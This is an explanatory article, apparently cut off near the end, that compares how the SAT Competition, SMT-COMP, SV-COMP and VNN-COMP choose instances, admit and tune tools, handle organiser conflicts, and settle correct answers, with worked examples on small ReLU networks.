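# Benchmarking methods from SAT, SMT and software verification competitions, and their use for neural network verifiers

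## What verification competitions compare, and the four competitions discussed here

A verification competition is a recurring event at which organisers collect a large set of problems, run many automated reasoning tools on them under the same limits, and rank the tools by the results. Automated reasoning tools are programs that answer logical questions, such as whether a formula has a solution or whether a piece of software can ever crash. Researchers have held these competitions for more than twenty years. Users consult the results to choose a tool, and developers use them to find out where their own tool is slow or wrong.

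The SAT Competition compares solvers for propositional logic, SMT-COMP compares solvers for richer formulas that include arithmetic, SV-COMP compares tools that check computer programs, and VNN-COMP (the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition) compares tools that prove properties of neural networks. VNN-COMP is the youngest of the four. Its organisers had to decide which problems to include, how to measure time, what to do when two tools disagree, and how heavily to penalise a wrong answer. The older competitions had already answered these questions in their own ways. The VNN-COMP organisers copied some of the existing rules, wrote different ones in other cases, and have so far left out some practices.

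### What each kind of tool decides

A SAT (satisfiability) solver takes a formula whose variables can only be true or false and looks for values that make the formula true. The formula is usually a list of clauses, each of them an "or", and a solution has to make every clause true. For example, setting both a and b to true satisfies the clauses "a or b", "not a or b" and "a or not b", so the solver should answer sat, meaning that a solution exists. If the formula also includes "not a or not b", each of the four ways to set a and b breaks one clause, so the solver should answer unsat, meaning that no solution exists.

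SMT stands for satisfiability modulo theories. An SMT solver solves the same problem for formulas that also contain numbers, arrays or strings of bits, and a background theory defines what those symbols mean. For example, the formula x > 2 and y > 2 and x + y < 6 is sat over the real numbers, with x = y = 2.5 as one solution. Over the integers it is unsat, because x and y must each be at least 3, so their sum is at least 6.

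A software verifier takes a program and a property, and decides whether every run of the program has that property. Suppose a C function computes an absolute value by replacing x with −x when x is negative, and the property is that no operation on signed integers overflows. A 32-bit signed integer ranges from −2,147,483,648 to 2,147,483,647, so negating the smallest value overflows, and the verifier should report a violation. If the programmer adds a line that rejects this value, the property holds, and the verifier has to prove it for the more than four billion remaining inputs without trying each one.

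A neural network verifier takes a trained network, which is a function from a list of numbers to another list of numbers, together with a condition on the inputs and a condition on the outputs. Many networks consist of ReLU units, which output max(0, z) for a weighted sum z of their inputs. Here is a very small one. It has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each between 0 and 1; this is the input box. Two hidden units compute h₁ = max(0, x₁ − x₂) and h₂ = max(0, x₂ − x₁), and the output is y = h₁ + h₂. (The network computes the distance between its two inputs, which makes the right answers easy to see.)

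Neural network verifiers search for a counterexample, so sat means the property is violated and unsat means it is proven. Suppose an engineer wants y to stay below 0.8 everywhere in the box. The verifier searches the box for a point with y ≥ 0.8. The point x₁ = 1, x₂ = 0 gives y = 1, so the verdict is sat and the property fails. If the engineer only needs y < 1.5, the verifier searches for a point with y ≥ 1.5. No such point exists because y never exceeds 1, so the verdict is unsat and the property holds.

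Brix, Müller and colleagues (2023), in *First Three Years of the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP)*, define the verification problem as checking whether every input x that meets a pre-condition φ has an output N(x) that meets a post-condition ψ. The verifier searches for an x that meets φ but whose output breaks ψ. This formulation and the names of the verdicts come from the SAT community. In image classification, φ is typically the condition that x differs from a given photograph by at most ε in any pixel, and ψ is the condition that the class stays the same.

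*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark made of SAT problems. Edoardo Manino of the University of Manchester generated random formulas and translated each one into a ReLU network with one input per variable. The first output reaches 1 exactly when the inputs, read as true and false, satisfy the formula. The second output rises above zero when an input lies strictly between 0 and 1, which rules such inputs out. A verifier that handles these networks is in effect a SAT solver, so the general verification problem is at least as hard as SAT.

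VNN-COMP uses two file formats. ONNX (Open Neural Network Exchange) stores the network. VNN-LIB stores the specification, and version 1.0 is a subset of SMT-LIB, the input language of SMT solvers. The engineer's first property looks like this:

```
(declare-const X_0 Real)
(declare-const X_1 Real)
(declare-const Y_0 Real)
(assert (>= X_0 0.0))
(assert (<= X_0 1.0))
(assert (>= X_1 0.0))
(assert (<= X_1 1.0))
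(assert (>= Y_0 0.8))
```

Version 1.0 had no well-defined syntax, so every team wrote its own parser and the tools accepted slightly different files. It also could not express some properties. In a benchmark on electric power networks, for example, the sines and cosines of the constraints had to be built into the neural network itself. Version 2.0, which appeared in 2026, has a formal grammar and types and allows nonlinear operations and several networks in one specification. All 24 benchmarks in that year's regular track came in both versions, and four of the six in the extended track came only in version 2.0.

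### The shared form of a comparison

All four competitions have the same basic structure. The organisers assemble many instances, each of which is one problem given to a tool. SV-COMP's organisers call an instance a "verification task" and SMT-COMP's call it a "benchmark", but in VNN-COMP a benchmark is a set of related instances that the organisers score together. Each tool gets one attempt at each instance, with a time limit. It may answer sat, unsat or unknown, or the software-verification equivalents false, true and unknown. In practice, a crash or timeout counts as unknown.

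Unknown is an ordinary result, as the small network above shows. A quick way to analyse the network is to bound each unit separately. Since x₁ − x₂ lies between −1 and 1, h₁ and h₂ each lie between 0 and 1, so y is at most 2. That bound does not exclude y ≥ 1.5, and a search for counterexamples finds none, so a verifier that stops here can only answer unknown. A better verifier splits the problem into the cases x₁ ≥ x₂ and x₁ < x₂. In each case one hidden unit is always zero, so y ≤ 1. Splitting takes time, and the number of cases can double with every unit. Konstantin Kaulen entered a deliberately minimal verifier, SuperSimple, in VNN-COMP 2026. It searches for a counterexample, tries to bound the output without splitting, and stops if neither works. It solved 1,551 of the 3,373 regular instances, while the winner, α,β-CROWN, which does split, solved 3,164.

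A winner in the older competitions can leave most of its instances unsolved. SMT-COMP's *Equality (Single Query Track)* (2025) gives results on 4,426 instances, each with a 20-minute limit. The solver cvc5 won with 1,714 correct answers and no errors, and ran out of time on the other 2,712.

A count of solved instances means little without the time limit and the machine. *Our FLoC 2026* (2026), by SAtRes, a research group that entered the 2026 SAT Competition, gives the winners' totals. The best sequential solver solved 276 instances with a limit of 5,000 seconds per instance. The best solver in the 32-core track solved 300 with a limit of 1,000 seconds, and the only qualified entrant in the 800-core track solved 301 with a limit of 200 seconds. These totals are within 25 instances of each other because the organisers cut the time limit as they added processors.

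### Why unsat is harder to check

Anyone can check a sat verdict if the tool provides the solution. For a SAT formula, the checker reads the clauses once and confirms that the solution satisfies each one. For a network, the checker computes the output at the given point and compares it with the specification, though rounding makes this check less exact.

An unsat verdict is a claim about every candidate. A formula with 100 variables has about 10³⁰ assignments, and an input box for a network contains infinitely many points, so testing a thousand candidates without finding a counterexample does not prove the claim. A proof certificate can confirm it by recording the reasoning in a form that a small independent program checks step by step. However, certificates can grow very large, and the tool has to be built to write them.

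Without certificates, organisers can do little to check unsatisfiable answers. The PB Competition's *PB'26 competition WBO* (2026), a results page for solvers of linear constraints over 0/1 variables, warns that "an UNSATISFIABLE answer is not reliable". A separate program checks every satisfiable answer, but for unsatisfiable answers the organisers check only that no other solver found a solution.

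The SAT Competition requires solvers in the Main track to write a proof file for each unsat verdict, and a checker then verifies the proof, according to the competition's *Output Format* page. VNN-COMP has no such requirement, and Ladner and colleagues call it a longer-term goal. This limits how far a reader can trust the VNN-COMP ranking. Of the 3,164 regular instances that α,β-CROWN solved in 2026, 1,982 were unsat. If one of those verdicts had been wrong, the scoring would have exposed it only if another tool produced a valid counterexample. A verifier is sound if every property it reports as proven holds. Agreement among tools is weak evidence of soundness when several of them use the same bounding techniques.

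### The four competitions

| Competition | First year | Size of the latest edition | Infrastructure | Unit of score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAT Competition | 2002 | 2026: 300 to 600 Main-track instances planned. 2025: 400 instances, 26 sequential and 8 parallel solvers | University cluster in Karlsruhe; Amazon Web Services (AWS) for the parallel track | PAR-2, in seconds (lower is better) |
| SMT-COMP | 2005 | 2026: five tracks, with 400 instances planned for the parallel track alone | 168 cluster nodes at LMU Munich; one 128-processor machine for the parallel track | Fewest errors, then instances solved, then time |
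| SV-COMP | 2012 | 2026: 36,402 C and 1,731 Java instances; 61 C and 11 Java verifiers | Compute cluster running BenchExec | Points |
| VNN-COMP | 2020 | 2026: 13 tools, 24 regular benchmarks, 3,373 instances | AWS, with a choice of three machine types | Points, rescaled so that the best tool on each benchmark gets 100 |

The SAT Competition (2026) defines PAR-2 as the average runtime over all instances, with each unsolved instance counted as twice the time limit. BenchExec is an open-source program that runs a tool under enforced resource limits and measures how much of each resource it uses.

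The instance counts differ by two orders of magnitude, partly because the time limits differ. The SAT Competition ran 400 instances in 2025. Its *Competition Tracks* page gives a limit of 5,000 seconds for each, so a solver that timed out on all of them would occupy a machine for 23 days. In the regular track of VNN-COMP 2026, the worst case is 5.5 days. Total computing time also limits the number of instances. Winterer, Jonáš and Kolárik (2026), in *21st International Satisfiability Modulo Theories Competition (SMT-COMP 2026)*, report that the 2025 edition used 9.98 CPU years, which left little time to look into errors before the results were due, and they cut the number of instances for 2026.

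SV-COMP, by contrast, has grown. Beyer and Strejček (2026), in *Evaluating Software Verifiers for C, Java, and SV-LIB*, count 36,402 C instances, up from 33,353 a year earlier. One person organised each of the first 13 editions, Tomáš Vojnar in 2018 and Dirk Beyer in every other year. A committee took over in 2025, and for 2026 it gained members whose only job is to check whether tools qualify.

VNN-COMP grew out of a 2019 symposium on neural network verification, according to its site, and the first edition, in 2020, was a friendly event with no winner. Eight teams ran their tools on their own computers, with 4 to 40 processors and 16 to 756 GB of memory, and Brix and colleagues acknowledge that this made the reported results incomparable. Most of VNN-COMP's resemblance to the older competitions dates from the next two years. In 2021 the organisers required the ONNX and VNN-LIB formats and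 ran every tool themselves on rented AWS machines of equal cost, and in 2022 they automated installation and testing. The number of benchmarks rose from 5 in 2020 to 12 in 2022, and to 30 in 2026 with the extended track included.

### The Dagstuhl seminar of October 2025

Some organisers of the older competitions met at Schloss Dagstuhl, a German centre for computer science seminars, from 26 to 31 October 2025 to discuss their methods. The report on Seminar 25441, *Competitions and Empirical Evaluations in Automated Reasoning* by Fichte, Järvisalo and colleagues, lists 15 competitions whose organisers or stakeholders took part. The list includes the SAT Competition, SMT-COMP and SV-COMP, as well as competitions in theorem proving, planning, model counting and other areas. It does not include VNN-COMP, so the seminar's conclusions come from people involved in related competitions.

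The participants' main conclusion was that no universal methodology guarantees robust and fair competitions. They thought good practice depends on the competition's goals, the existing tools and the community's habits. Someone designing a comparison of neural network verifiers therefore cannot justify a rule only by pointing out that the SAT Competition uses it. The participants still wanted competition organisers to argue for their choice of instances, document configurations and resources, and publish several rankings where users have different needs, even if the rankings contradict each other.

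The participants also worried about how competitions influence research. A rule that a competition adopts tends to become the standard for papers in the field, and too much attention to the "best" result can narrow what researchers count as progress. The participants considered neutral instance sets ideal, but since nobody can always guarantee neutrality, they thought an open account of a set's strengths and weaknesses might be more useful. The follow-ups they agreed on included a survey of the methodological lessons across all these competitions.

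## Choosing the instances and admitting the tools

A solver can come first on one set of instances and fifth on another, so whoever picks the instances can strongly influence the ranking. In all four competitions, some people supply instances and also enter tools, and teams can study much of the benchmark material before the tools run. Most selection rules address one of these two situations.

### How the older competitions pick instances

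The SAT Competition gets many of its formulas from the entrants. In 2017 it began requiring every team in the Main track to submit 20 new formulas. At least ten of them had to take MiniSat, a small and well-known solver, more than a minute to solve, but take the team's own solver no more than an hour. These limits exclude formulas that every solver handles at once and formulas that none can solve. Each team knows its own 20 formulas in advance, but all teams have this advantage, and 20 is a small part of several hundred.

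SV-COMP uses a public collection of programs, and anyone can propose additions. The organisers sort the tasks into categories, partly by property (memory safety, overflow, termination) and partly by the kind of program, which lets a specialised tool compete only where it applies. Because the collection is public, teams can find and report faulty tasks before the competition, but they can also test their tools on every task.

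SMT-COMP has the most explicit procedure. Its instances come from SMT-LIB, a public library that groups formulas by logic, which determines the symbols they may contain. One logic, for example, allows integer arithmetic without multiplication of variables. Under the 2026 rules of Winterer and colleagues, the organisers may first drop unsuitable instances and shrink any family (a group of similar instances, usually one directory of the library) that would otherwise dominate. They prefer instances with an application outside SMT research. For the Single Query track, they then remove every instance that all solvers solved in under one second in the editions from 2018 to 2024. This filter is mild because one slow solver is enough to keep an instance in.

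Next, the organisers limit how many instances each logic contributes. A logic with up to 300 instances contributes all of them, one with 301 to 600 contributes 300, and one with 601 to 1,000 contributes half. A logic with n instances, where n is above 1,000, contributes 500 + (n − 1000)/10. This formula is new in 2026. Under the previous year's rules, described in *20th International Satisfiability Modulo Theories Competition (SMT-COMP 2025)* by Bobot, Déharbe and colleagues (2025), every logic with more than 600 instances contributed half. A logic with 20,000 instances would have contributed 10,000 in 2025 and contributes 2,400 in 2026. In logics with more than 600 instances, the selection script first draws one instance from each new family and then fills the remaining places at random. Without this step, random selection could easily leave out a new application in a logic with thousands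 of older formulas.

The 2026 organisers also switched to the previous year's release of SMT-LIB. In 2025, contributors could submit new formulas until 12 April, and the library's maintainers planned to release them around the end of that month. Solvers were due in June, so a team that contributed formulas had more time with them than its rivals. With the older release, everyone has had access to the same material for about a year, but teams could have seen every formula in the competition beforehand.

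### Scrambling and random seeds

If the instances are public, a solver could in principle store the answers and look them up. SMT-COMP therefore runs every file through a scrambler, which slightly changes how the file is written without changing the problem. It also deletes the descriptive lines, one of which can record the expected answer. The rules treat recognising instances by their syntax as cheating.

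The scrambling and the random selection both need a random seed that the organisers cannot choose to suit a particular solver, so each entrant submits an integer. The organisers add these up modulo 2³⁰, leaving out the numbers of their own solvers. They then add 100 times the opening value of the New York Stock Exchange Composite Index, rounded down, on a day after the final solver deadline. For example, if the index opened at 20,123.45, they would add 2,012,345. Nobody can predict that number when the solvers are due, and anyone can check it afterwards.

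In VNN-COMP, a benchmark's proposer can supply a script that creates new instances by generating specifications from a seed. If the organisers draw a new seed after the teams have submitted their tools, the teams compete on different specifications from the ones they tuned on. The Collins Aerospace benchmark, whose networks predict the remaining life of aircraft parts, uses such a script to pick random points from a test set and build robustness and monotonicity properties around them. The script for VGGNet16, a large image classifier, uses a seed to choose which pixels may change.

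This method protects better against stored answers than scrambling does, because knowing the answer to the old instance helps little with the new one. But the networks stay the same, so a team can still tune its settings to each network.

Some benchmarks do not change. ACAS Xu, a set of 45 small networks for aircraft collision avoidance, always has the same 186 instances, which come from checking four properties on every network and six more on one network each. The benchmark on electric power networks, ml4acopf, has a fixed seed, and its proposers adjusted the properties until a simple gradient attack under that seed found no counterexample. A gradient attack moves an input step by step in the direction that brings the output closer to a violation. With a different seed, the attack could find a counterexample.

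*The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) states that participants chose their tool parameters before the final test sets became public. Ladner and colleagues do not repeat this statement for 2026.

### VNN-COMP: proposals, votes and time limits

Anyone, including entrants, can propose a benchmark for VNN-COMP, and the tool teams then vote. The competition has no standing library or selection script. A benchmark enters the regular track if at least half of the tool participants vote for it. If it gets at least one vote but fewer than half, it enters the extended track, which has its own ranking. Between 2025 and 2026 the regular track grew from 16 benchmarks to 24, while the extended track shrank from 9 to 6.

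The vote prevents a benchmark that only one or two tools can read from deciding the main ranking. It also gives teams influence over which benchmarks they face, and a team has a reason to vote for those its tool handles well. None of the older competitions gives entrants this kind of vote on the final set.

Entrants also supplied 13 of the 24 regular benchmarks in 2026. The α,β-CROWN team proposed seven of these, one with outside partners. The results give mixed evidence on whether this helped the team. PyRAT, which came third, averaged 54 points out of 100 on those seven benchmarks and 84 on the other 17. But α,β-CROWN scored 100 on each of the other 17 and lost points only on three of its own. Without its seven benchmarks, it would still have beaten the runner-up, Vibecheck, by 1,700 points to about 1,630.

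Proposers also decide which instances to leave out, and this can affect the results more than who the proposers are. For the CIFAR-100 benchmark, the α,β-CROWN team removed every image that plain CROWN, a fast bounding method, could already verify. SuperSimple, whose proofs rely on CROWN and an optimised version of it, then proved none of the remaining properties. That result reflects the filter more than the general usefulness of simple methods on such networks.

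For the ViT benchmark of small vision transformers, the team also removed nearly all instances with a counterexample. The proposers warn that the benchmark may therefore fail to expose unsound verifiers. In 2026 a tool called ACT reported that all 200 properties held, while the next best tool, α,β-CROWN, proved 123. ACT may have been right, but an unsound tool could have reported the same result on these instances without being penalized. The CIFAR-100 proposers kept about 18% of instances with known counterexamples to catch unsound tools.

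Proposers also set the time limit for each instance. The limits for a benchmark can total at most 6 hours, so a proposer must choose between many short instances and a few long ones. The safeNLP benchmark for sentence classifiers has 1,080 instances of 20 seconds each. ACAS Xu gets 116 seconds per instance, although some of its properties originally took days. The CORA team gave its image classifiers only 30 seconds on average because it wanted to reward fast verification.

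Two benchmarks exceed the cap. In the 2026 table, LinearizeNN has a total of 15.0 hours and ml4acopf 11.5 hours, averages of 15 and 10 minutes per instance. Ladner and colleagues give no reason. The extra time probably mattered little on LinearizeNN, where nine tools solved all 60 instances. On ml4acopf, no tool solved every instance and the scores were far apart, so a shorter limit could have changed them. Someone running a similar comparison should either enforce the cap or record each exception with its reason.

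### Settings for each benchmark

Most verifiers have many settings, such as which bounding method to try first, how many subproblems to send to the graphics card at once, and when to start splitting. In VNN-COMP, each team writes the script that starts its tool. The script receives the network, the specification and the time limit, and can choose different settings for each benchmark.

Teams use this freedom to different degrees. NNV's developers adapt their method to the benchmark, and PyRAT's developers described choosing analysis modes the same way in 2025. Agate's developer changed only the batch size, reducing it for large models. NeuralSAT's developers report no tuning, and their tool came second in 2025 and fourth in 2026, so a high place does not require careful tuning. The α,β-CROWN team publishes its competition version separately and asks people to use the main version unless they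 are reproducing the results. Users of the main version should therefore not expect exactly the performance in the ranking.

SMT-COMP restricts this more. Every file names its logic, so a solver can have a strategy for each logic, but scrambling and the ban on recognising instances are meant to stop it from having one for each family. Solvers in the SAT Competition also have to pick a strategy from the formula itself, and verifiers in SV-COMP from the program and its property. These limits bring the test closer to ordinary use, where nobody has prepared settings for the user's problem.

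There is a case for letting each team tune its own tool, as VNN-COMP does, because neural network verifiers are young, networks differ greatly in size and structure, and a poor default setting can hide a good method. The results show what a method can achieve in expert hands but not what a newcomer would get, and the 2026 organisers list less tuning among their ideas for future editions. A program could instead search for good settings, an approach Kaulen and Hoos study in *Automated algorithm configuration of α,β-CROWN* (2026). Organisers could give every tool the same search budget on training instances and then test it on others, which would at least make the tuning effort equal.

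### When a benchmark becomes too easy

A benchmark stops being useful for ranking once every serious tool solves it. Konstantin Kaulen entered SuperSimple, a minimal tool, partly to find such benchmarks. If SuperSimple solves almost every instance in a benchmark, that benchmark can no longer measure progress among the best tools.

| Benchmark (2026) | Instances | Tools that solved all | Solved by α,β-CROWN | Solved by SuperSimple |
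|---|---|---|---|---|
| MalBeWare (malware classifiers) | 150 | 1 | 150 | 149 |
| CORA | 180 | 0 | 152 | 147 |
| safeNLP | 1,080 | 2 | 1,080 | 823 |
| ACAS Xu | 186 | 3 | 186 | 92 |
| LinearizeNN | 60 | 9 | 60 | 15 |
| ReluSplitter | 120 | 2 | 120 | 52 |
| CIFAR-100 | 200 | 0 | 160 | 33 |

MalBeWare is the clearest case, since SuperSimple missed only one instance. CORA has 28 instances that no tool solved, but SuperSimple came within five instances of the best result, so the benchmark still hardly separates a minimal tool from the winner. SuperSimple's total of 1,551 solved instances also needs some care, because 823 of them come from safeNLP.

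SuperSimple is much better at finding counterexamples than at proving properties. Across the regular track it found 1,007 violations, 85% as many as α,β-CROWN, but it proved 544 properties, 27% as many. On safeNLP it found all 662 violations that any tool found. The sat instances in these benchmarks are therefore mostly easy, and the tools differ mainly in how many properties they prove.

A weak baseline can also fail to show that a benchmark is saturated. On LinearizeNN, the baseline solved a quarter of the instances, while nine other tools solved all of them. It therefore helps to check the leading tool's results too. α,β-CROWN solved every instance in 13 of the 24 regular benchmarks and 94% of instances overall. When the leading tool solves nearly everything, the ranking at the top depends on a small number of instances. The 209 instances that α,β-CROWN did not solve are concentrated in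 a few benchmarks, with 77 in ViT.

SMT-COMP's filter would not help much here, because it removes an instance only if every solver was fast on it. Agate, which had a bug in its counterexample output, solved nothing on LinearizeNN, so the filter would keep all of that benchmark's instances. A rule based on, say, the median tool would remove more.

ReluSplitter, by Linhan Li and ThanhVu Nguyen, makes old instances harder instead of discarding them. A ReLU unit is stable if its input has the same sign everywhere in the input box. A stable unit acts as a linear function there, so the verifier does not need to split on it. ReluSplitter rewrites the network so that stable units become unstable while the output stays the same for every input.

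A small calculation shows how such a rewrite is possible. Suppose the input z of a unit always lies between 1 and 3, so the unit simply returns z. For every z,

z = 2 + max(0, z − 2) − max(0, 2 − z).

The right-hand side contains two ReLU units, and each is zero for some values of z in its range and positive for others. A verifier now has to approximate them or split into cases. The function is the same, so the correct verdict does not change.

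The 2026 ReluSplitter benchmark rewrites instances from ACAS Xu and three older image benchmarks. Its proposers shortened the time limits of the original instances and gave the rewritten ones three times as long. The new benchmark was harder for mid-ranked tools. PyRAT, for example, solved all of ACAS Xu but only 78% of ReluSplitter. The top tools, α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck, both solved all 120 instances. Nobody trains networks with the artificial units that the rewrite adds, so a tool could rank higher by learning to undo the rewrite without getting better at real networks.

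Kaulen's own benchmark, Challenging Certified Training, takes hard instances from real networks. He first ran α,β-CROWN for up to 1,000 seconds on each of 60,000 properties of image classifiers trained to be easy to verify, and it timed out on 2,994. For each of the six networks he then sampled two properties that took up to 10 seconds, two that took 10 to 100, three that took 100 to 1,000, and three that timed out. In the competition, α,β-CROWN solved 38 of the 60 sampled instances and Vibecheck solved 33. This method gives a good spread of difficulty, but it measures difficulty with only one of the competing tools. Another tool might solve some of the "hard" instances quickly, and the sampling disadvantages α,β-CROWN by including 18 instances on which it had already timed out. Calibrating with several tools would reduce this bias.

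### Which tools may enter

SMT-COMP's organisers have spent the most effort on tools that contain other tools. The rules generally ban portfolio solvers, which run two or more SMT solvers on the same problem, because they could win with other people's work, though the 2026 rules allow them in the parallel track. A wrapper tool passes only parts of a problem to another solver, such as the part without quantifiers. The rules forbid it from passing on a problem in the same logic as the original.

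A derived tool extends a solver written by a different group, for example by adding a preprocessing step, and may run that solver on the whole problem. Its name must begin with the original solver's name. Since 2025 its developers have also had to submit the original solver, so that the organisers can run both and see what the extension adds. In 2026 the organisers began to require the source code of derived tools, arguing that others can reuse the improvements only if they can read them. To win a division, a derived tool must also beat the original solver by at least 10% on PAR-2.

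The VNN-COMP rules contain no such definitions. SuperSimple might count as a derived tool in SMT-COMP because it uses auto_LiRPA, the bounding library that the α,β-CROWN team developed for its own verifier. Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak produced another tool, Vibecheck, in two months with the coding assistant Claude Code. It combines several known techniques, including one modelled on α-CROWN. SMT-COMP's definition covers tools based on another group's solver, but gives little guidance on a program that a language model wrote from other groups' published methods.

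VNN-COMP does not generally require source code either. PyRAT is closed source, with a free licence for academic research, and several tools need commercial software such as Gurobi or MATLAB. Teams only have to supply scripts that install everything automatically. SMT-COMP does not require source code from ordinary entrants, but the public must be able to obtain every solver and use it for academic evaluation.

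VNN-COMP also admits tools that do not claim to be sound. SobolBox samples the network and searches for extreme outputs, and its developer describes its unsat answers as "high-confidence but unsound". The 2026 scoring still credited it with 204 of these answers, each earning as many points as a proof, and it got full marks on the LinearizeNN benchmark. Organisers could admit such tools for comparison and rank them separately, or give them points only for counterexamples.

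### Organisers who compete

In a small field, the people willing to organise a competition are often those who write the tools. Six of the nine people who wrote the VNN-COMP 2026 report were on teams that entered the competition. Their teams entered seven of the 13 tools, including Vibecheck, which came second. None of the nine was on the winning team. The report lists every team's members, so readers can see the overlap, but its rules do not mention recusal.

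SMT-COMP also lets organisers compete, under written conditions. The 2026 rules disclose that Martin Jonáš works on the solver Q3B and Tomáš Kolárik on OpenSMT and SMTS. Organisers with a link to an entrant must stay out of decisions on faulty instances and unclear rules, and the seed calculation leaves out their numbers. In SV-COMP, Dirk Beyer's group develops CPAchecker and Jan Strejček's group develops Symbiotic, both regular entrants. A jury with a member from each participating team oversees SV-COMP. VNN-COMP could adopt the disclosure and recusal rules with almost no effort. They would matter most for rulings on disputed results, because a single ruling can change a tool's score by 150 points or more.

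## Establishing the correct answer

Organisers need to know whether a verdict is correct to score it. They can store the correct answer with each instance, require evidence that a separate program can check, or compare the answers of different tools. VNN-COMP's organisers rarely know the answer in advance and check evidence only for violations, so they rely on comparing answers when a tool claims to have proven a property.

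### Stored verdicts

Every SV-COMP task consists of a program, a property and an expected result. Beyer and Strejček, in *Improvements in Software Verification and Witness Validation*, call a verdict incorrect if it differs from the expected result. A verdict is correct only if it matches the expected result and, where the rules require a witness, a separate program confirms that witness.

A task's expected result can be wrong, so SV-COMP gives the teams two chances to object. During a training phase, the organisers run the submitted tools repeatedly and show everyone the results. A team whose tool disagrees with an expected result can fix the tool or report the task. The organisers freeze the tasks about two weeks before this phase ends. After the final runs, the teams inspect the results and may challenge tasks. The organisers mark invalid tasks as void and leave them out of the scores.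 A jury helps to settle disputes.

This process works best when at least one tool contradicts the stored result, because its team then has a reason to investigate. If the stored result is wrong and every tool makes the same mistake, no team has a reason to challenge it. A property's definition can also be ambiguous, as SV-COMP's definition of "tracked" memory, part of memory safety, was until the organisers reworded it in 2025.

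SMT-LIB files have a status field that contains sat, unsat or unknown. If the status is sat or unsat, a solver that reports the opposite has made an error. If the status is unknown, SMT-COMP at first counts any sat or unsat answer as correct. To deal with disagreements, Winterer and colleagues identify the solvers that made no error on instances with a known status in the same division (a group of related logics). If two of these solvers disagree on an instance of unknown status, the organisers remove it from the scoring and publish the disagreement.

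Suppose solvers A and B answer unsat and solver C answers sat. If none of them has made an error elsewhere in the division, SMT-COMP removes the instance and no solver's score changes. If C has made an error elsewhere in the division, its answer cannot remove the instance, and A and B keep their credit. Under the rules C also gets credit for its answer, but this hardly helps C, because SMT-COMP ranks solvers first by errors and only then by the number of solved instances.

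Removing instances on which solvers disagree avoids penalizing a solver for an answer that nobody can refute. However, a solver then gets no credit for a correct answer to a hard question if another solver gets it wrong. A wrong answer still counts as correct if no other solver contradicts it.

SMT-COMP also uses votes in its Unsat-Core Track, where a solver must return an unsatisfiable subset of the assertions. The organisers run other solvers that had no errors in the division on that subset. They accept the subset if more of these solvers answer unsat than sat.

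In the SAT Competition's Main track, a solver has to supply a solution or a proof, which a checker tests. The track therefore doesn't need a stored status or a vote to settle disagreements.

### Trusted values in the Model Checking Contest

The Model Checking Contest compares tools that analyse Petri nets, which are models of concurrent systems. The tools answer questions such as how many states a net can reach or whether it can deadlock. The organisers usually do not know the answers, so they compute "trusted values" from the tools' answers.

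They begin by measuring how reliable each tool is. Let V be the set of values on which a majority of the tools agree, with at least three tools in agreement. Let V_tool be the part of V on which a particular tool gave the agreed value. The tool's confidence is

C_tool = |V_tool| / |V|.

If V contains 10,000 values and a tool matches 9,980 of them, its confidence is 0.998. The rules exclude results that a tool did not compute, but the formula does not show how. If V is the same for every tool, a tool that computes only half the values, all correctly, has a confidence of 0.5. The organisers probably count only the values that each tool attempted, but anyone who copies the formula has to decide which values to count.

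The organisers then hold a vote on every question, weighted by each tool's confidence. Suppose two tools with confidence 0.99 and 0.98 answer true, and three tools with confidence 0.6 answer false. The total is 1.97 for true and 1.80 for false, so true becomes the trusted value even though more tools answered false. If only two tools answer and they disagree, the organisers accept the answer from the tool with the higher confidence. If only one tool answers, they accept its value when its confidence is at least 0.997; otherwise they treat the answer as unknown.

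Confidence measures how often a tool agrees with the others, which can differ from how often it is right. If three tools use the same faulty library, their shared error can become the trusted value, and a tool with the right answer then loses both confidence and points. Confidence is also calculated from questions that at least three tools answered, which are probably the easier ones, yet it is used to decide whether to accept an answer that only one tool could give. A threshold of 0.997 allows three deviations in every thousand values, and these may be concentrated on the hard questions.

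This method would work poorly for neural network verifiers because there are few of them and some share code. For example, SuperSimple uses the bounding library from α,β-CROWN, so a bug in that library could make both tools give the same wrong answer, which would count as two votes.

### The burden of proof in VNN-COMP

Ladner and colleagues state that the correct answer to an instance is generally unknown beforehand. When tools disagree, the tool that claims a violation must support its claim with a counterexample. If the counterexample is valid, the correct verdict is sat, and otherwise the claim is wrong. This rule makes some sense, because a counterexample is easier to check than a proof.

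| Answers | What the scoring accepts | Error that can pass unnoticed |
|---|---|---|
| All tools say unsat | Unsat, with points for every tool | A counterexample exists, but no tool found it |
| One tool gives a valid counterexample, the others say unsat | Sat, and the others lose points | None, apart from rounding problems |
| One tool gives an invalid counterexample, the others say unsat | Unsat, and the tool that claimed a violation loses points | The violation is real, but the tool reported a wrong point |
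| One tool alone says unsat, the others say unknown | Unsat, with points for that tool | The claimed proof is wrong |

Only a valid counterexample establishes the correct answer. An invalid one shows that a tool made a mistake, but not that the property holds.

In 2026, a late bug in the code that writes Agate's counterexamples made them invalid, and the organisers penalised 955 of its answers. Agate's verdicts were probably right on several benchmarks, because the number of penalised answers equals the number of violations that the best tools found: 17 on the Collins benchmark for aircraft parts, 12 on TLLVerifyBench, 8 on the distribution-shift benchmark and 6 on cersyve. Other tools supplied valid counterexamples, so the organisers still established the right answers. If only Agate had found a violation, a tool with a false proof would have received points.

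An unsat claim from a single tool has already caused trouble on the ViT benchmark. *SoundnessBench* (Zhou, Shen et al., 2024) reports that the verifier Marabou claimed to have proven every property in this benchmark in 2023, but the result later turned out to be unsound because of a problem in how Marabou used an external solver. No participant could find a counterexample for any property, so comparing the tools' answers could not expose the error.

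ACT's 2026 claim to have proven the whole benchmark, described in the previous section, also affected other tools' scores, because these are relative to the best tool on each benchmark. α,β-CROWN's score there fell from 100 to 61.5. If the organisers had left ACT out of this benchmark, α,β-CROWN's overall lead over Vibecheck would have grown from 65 to 69 points. The order at the top would have stayed the same, though it could have changed in a closer competition.

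### What SobolBox can earn without proofs

SobolBox, by Sarthak Das, is a useful test of these rules because it never proves anything. It runs the network at points spread evenly over the input box, then uses optimisation to look for more extreme outputs near the most promising points. It reports unsat if the range of outputs it has found excludes a violation. Das calls these answers unsound because the true range may be wider.

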